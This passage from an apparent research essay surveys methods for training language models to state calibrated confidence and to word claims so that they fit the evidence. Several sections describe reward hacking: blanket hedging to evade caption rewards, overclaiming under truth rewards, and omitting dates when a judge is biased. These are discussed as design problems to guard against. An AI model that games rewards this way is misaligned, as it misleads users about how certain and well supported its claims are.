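The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as one would expect from a model that reports nearly 100% confidence every time. RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It reduced the error only slightly more than using a second model did, but it needs only one model, and outside HotpotQA its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

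In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost the same accuracy. The reward mattered more than the instruction to reflect. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

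The error of 0.21 outside the training subject is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) addresses this by training a model to list several candidate answers, each with its own confidence. When only one answer can be right, a further reward keeps the total confidence at or below 1. Such a model could tell a user that Los Angeles and New York are both possible answers and how likely each is.

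Other successors change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains confidence separately from reasoning so that neither interferes with the other. In the second paper's comparison, an RLCR model was less well calibrated on harder problems. Its calibration error was 0.05 on a standard mathematics test, where it got 90% of the answers right, and 0.22 on problems from a 2024 competition, where it got 33% right.

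The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tried a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. After more than 400 training steps, the model's average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The experiment involved little tuning, so it shows only that a good reward doesn't automatically produce good calibration. Training the same model directly on examples of well-calibrated confidence reduced its calibration error to about 0.03.

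### Training the wording

RLCR trains a model to express its confidence as a number, but most users read sentences. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train the wording itself. In the first stage, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model summarised them, adding confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so a probability of 60% gave a reward of −0.51 and a probability of 5% gave −3.

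This training rewards the model for what a reader can conclude from its text, so the model can express uncertainty with a percentage, a phrase such as "I am fairly sure" or a list of alternatives. Human readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its text than from that of a model trained only to get facts right, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. Simulated readers also did better on science and biomedical questions, which the training had not covered.

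The model's biographies also contained more correct claims, partly because it wrote more claims that were true but less precise. Band and colleagues had not asked for less precise claims, but the training produced them. A biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne shows the limits of the approach. The model wrote, "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." It was right to express uncertainty, but both options were wrong because Byrne was born in South Africa.

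Developers can also leave the model alone and edit its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for instance by generating 20 answers and measuring how far they agree.
2. Correct the estimate, using questions with known answers to learn how overconfident the model usually is.
3. Look up hedging phrases that convey the corrected confidence. The list records how confident each phrase sounds on average and how much readers differ about it.
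4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with phrases from the list.

This reduced the wording's calibration error by up to 58% across five models and three sets of questions, and worked better than telling a model to hedge when unsure. Yeh and colleagues used three small language models as the readers, though they checked the models' ratings against human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected. They also report gains of up to 66% in what they call faithfulness, but this measures how surprised a reader would be by the truth, not whether the words match the model's own uncertainty. They acknowledge that the new wording can be only as good as the confidence estimate it is based on.

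### Do models learn when they are wrong?

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They gave multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic to ten small models with downloadable weights. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. The test covered different topics from the training.

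The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Part of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the models first stated it in words and the researchers later read it from the models' activations.

Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, one Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test topics were less familiar, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score for picking one of four options at random, even though its accuracy was close to zero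 on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

So the models seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which was useful only close to the training material. They also seem to have learned to report how settled their answer was, and this carried over to new subjects. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers was the signal that transferred best from one set of questions to another.

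A settled answer is more often right, so this kind of confidence is useful. But users get no warning from it when a model has firmly learned something false. In a test of 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, the extra answers were unanimous for four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. These numbers are small, but users most need to be warned about errors of this kind.

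The study by Yax and colleagues covered only small models that answered without reasoning. A larger model that can reason or search may catch some of these errors, for example by finding a source that contradicts what it learned in training.

### What a reward for truth leaves out

All of these methods compare answers with the truth. At best, they teach a model how often answers of a certain kind are right, which reflects the balance of evidence but not its weight. If a claim has an even chance of being true, the best confidence to state under RLCR is 0.5, whether good trials conflict or nobody has run any. RLCR doesn't reward the model for telling the user which is the case.

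Rewarding a model for predicting the truth can teach it to use evidence. If claims from randomized trials hold up more often than claims from observational studies, a model that trains on enough of both should become more confident about the trials. This is useful, and may be enough for someone who only wants to know which claims are likely to be true. But the model can also get the reward without using the study at all. If most suspected side effects of one class of drugs turn out to be real, it can rely on that frequency alone, like the model that calls a trial double-blind because most similar trials are.

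A reward for truth can encourage overclaiming. Suppose a source reports only that users of a sleep medicine fell more often, and the model writes "The medicine causes falls" with a confidence of 0.9. If the medicine does cause falls, RLCR gives the model 0.99 points out of a possible 1, although the source doesn't justify the word "causes".

These rewards also need an answer key, and many questions with partial evidence don't have one. Nobody can mark the causal claim about the sleep medicine right or wrong until someone runs a good trial. Where a key exists, it may contain the errors of its time, such as the belief in 1950 that humans have 48 chromosomes.

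The HotpotQA training comes closest to rewarding assertions that the evidence supports, because removing a key paragraph removes evidence and usually makes a right answer less likely. A model can learn from this to lower its confidence when evidence is missing. But if it has memorized the answer, it gets the full reward for giving it even when the remaining paragraphs don't support it.

### Rewarding the fit between claim and evidence

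A more direct approach is to reward claims that match the evidence, whether or not they are true. Some of the clearest examples from 2026 come from training models to write captions, where a judge can compare each claim with the picture or video. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a caption into small claims and checks them against the video. Claims that are supported by the video and appear in a reference caption earn the most. Supported details missing from the reference earn a limited amount, and unsupported claims earn nothing. The limit stops a model from raising its reward by padding captions with trivial details.

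A model can also exploit such a reward by hedging. If "possibly a dog" is harder to fault than "a dog", the model may learn to write "possibly" everywhere. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) guards against this by counting vague phrases. A caption is allowed a number of them that depends on its length, and each extra one reduces the reward by a fixed proportion. This discourages blanket hedging, but the count treats a warranted "possibly" the same as a needless one. A model describing a blurry picture, or answering a medical question from weak evidence, may need more hedges than the quota allows.

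Researchers have built rubrics for written claims that could serve as rewards, although they designed them for evaluation. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), a judge checks whether a claim lacks an important qualification that the evidence requires. A claim scores 1 if its wording already allows for every objection the evidence raises, and 5 if the evidence never establishes its main point. Hedges count as part of the claim, so a claim that says "often" isn't judged as if it said "always". James and colleagues score overstatement in scientific claims in a similar way.

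Used as rewards, both scales would only push a model toward weaker claims. "Smoking may cause cancer" contains no exaggeration, so it would get the best score on either scale, and a model could learn to say "may" about everything. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, avoids this by having a judge rate separately whether the evidence supports a reviewer's claim and whether the claim is overstated, understated or accurate in strength. A reward for accurate strength would penalise a needless "may" as well as a missing one.

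### Can an imperfect judge provide the reward?

Such a reward depends on a judge that makes mistakes, but some mistakes do little harm. Suppose a judge passes 90% of well-worded claims and 50% of inflated ones, and each pass earns 1 point. Well-worded claims then earn 0.9 points on average and inflated ones 0.5. The difference is smaller than a perfect judge would produce, so the model learns more slowly, but it still learns to prefer well-worded claims.

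The danger comes from judging errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a second reward, based on people's preferences, adds 0.2 to inflated claims for sounding confident. Inflated wording now earns 0.7, still less than the 0.9 for supported wording. But if the same judge passes 80% of claims that present old figures as current, those claims earn 1.0, and the model learns to leave out dates. A low average error rate therefore isn't enough, because the model will learn whichever kind of overclaim the judge misses most often. In ForceBench, judges with the best prompt still failed to prefer the supported wording in about a quarter of pairs. When a judge scores both wordings equally, the model has no reason to choose the supported one, and even a slight bonus for confidence can lead it to choose the inflated one.

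A judge can do less damage if it also reports how sure it is. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used such a judge in place of an answer key to train a model in mathematics. On a standard test, the model scored within 0.1 percentage points of one trained with the key, and 4 points above one trained on random rewards. On hard problems, it trailed the model trained with the key by 1.2 points, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment had only one training run. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because problems have definite answers and a judge can often rework them. But careful people often disagree about whether a passage fully supports a sentence.

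Developers can rely less on judges by controlling the evidence. They can remove a paragraph, as Damani and colleagues did, or write pairs of supported and inflated claims like those in ForceBench. They then know which claim deserves the reward because they created the difference themselves. But this method covers only the kinds of overclaim that the designers thought of, and people still have to check the examples.

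A judge that reads a single passage also can't reward a model for considering the weight of the evidence. "One observational study found more falls among users" fits its source, even if ten better studies found no increase. To catch this omission, the judge would need to read the other studies, which would take longer and make errors more likely.

A developer could combine the two kinds of reward, using truth to train the model's confidence and a judge to train its wording. The two rewards will sometimes conflict. If the model has good reason to think a medicine causes falls, but the study it cites shows only a correlation, the reward for truth favours "causes" and the judge favours "is associated with". The relative size of the two rewards then determines which wording the user reads.
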